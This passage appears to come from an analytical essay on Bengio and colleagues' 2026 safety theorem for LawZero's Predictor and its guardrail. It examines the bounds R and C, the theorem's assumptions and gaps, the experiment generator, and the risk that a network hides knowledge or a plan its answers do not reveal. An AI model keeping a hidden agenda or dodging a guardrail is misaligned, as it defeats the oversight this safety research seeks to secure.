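The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper concerns the question-answerer, which they call the Predictor, together with its guardrail. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit. The theorem says that at every stage of training,

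probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The definition of R groups possible Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the correct posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a thousand.

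The result is reassuring only if R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In one of their examples, harm requires a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all 10,000. The theorem does not assume independence, and the figure is only meant to give a sense of scale. They argue that C is small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, and so does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. They acknowledge that neither number can be calculated directly in practice. Searching for dangerous Predictors could show that R is large, but finding none would not prove that it is small.

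This argument gives little protection against a single harmful experiment. In the toxin example, one guardrail error is enough, and if 1% of Predictors make it, R for that harm is at least roughly 1% in some group. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing from the safety case. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, says the safety case also does not cover deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor.

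The theorem measures danger by the correct posterior for the available data, not by what is actually true, so Bengio and colleagues must also assume that the guardrail would be safe if it used that posterior. In their separate argument for accuracy, they assume that a correct model of the world is among those the system can consider, and that the Predictor approaches the posterior as computing increases. The argument also relies on rewriting the training data to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". This would be useful for science because the system would treat a published result as evidence that somebody reported it, not as an established fact. The paper specifies what the rewriting must achieve but does not give a complete method.

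Critics can also object that a useful scientific system has to be active, because it must run experiments and adapt to the results. Bengio and colleagues reply that people or auditable code can do this while the Predictor remains neutral. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, they would reward it for making predictions more accurate, not for its effects on the world. Results observed after deployment could be used only in a later training run. This is a reasonable way to protect the Predictor within one run, but a research programme involves many runs, and the experiment generator would influence which data each new run learned from. The theorem covers a single Predictor trained on fixed data, and the paper leaves out the design of a full agent.

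Another objection is that a network might contain knowledge that its answers do not reveal. The planned system would have to explain its predictions through explicit statements, each with its own probability. This should make a hidden plan harder to maintain, though Bengio and colleagues accept that it only partly solves the problem.

### Whether anyone has built the experiment generator

LawZero does not report building an experiment generator or a gain estimator in any of its three 2026 documents. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues described the Scientist AI as work in progress. Their system has a component called a generator, which proposes hypotheses and lines of reasoning rather than experiments. In July, LawZero said that it expected the system to help researchers with hypotheses and probabilities, and that it was researching agentic extensions.

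The March paper also seems to conflict with the 2025 plan. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories explain the data equally well, the Scientist AI will average their predictions rather than look for an experiment to tell them apart, and users will have no way to give it a drive to look for one. They add that scientifically revealing experiments can be harmful. One could reconcile the two documents by keeping the question-answerer passive and using a separate, human-controlled system to search for experiments. That system would need its own safety case, because the original would cover only the part that estimates probabilities.
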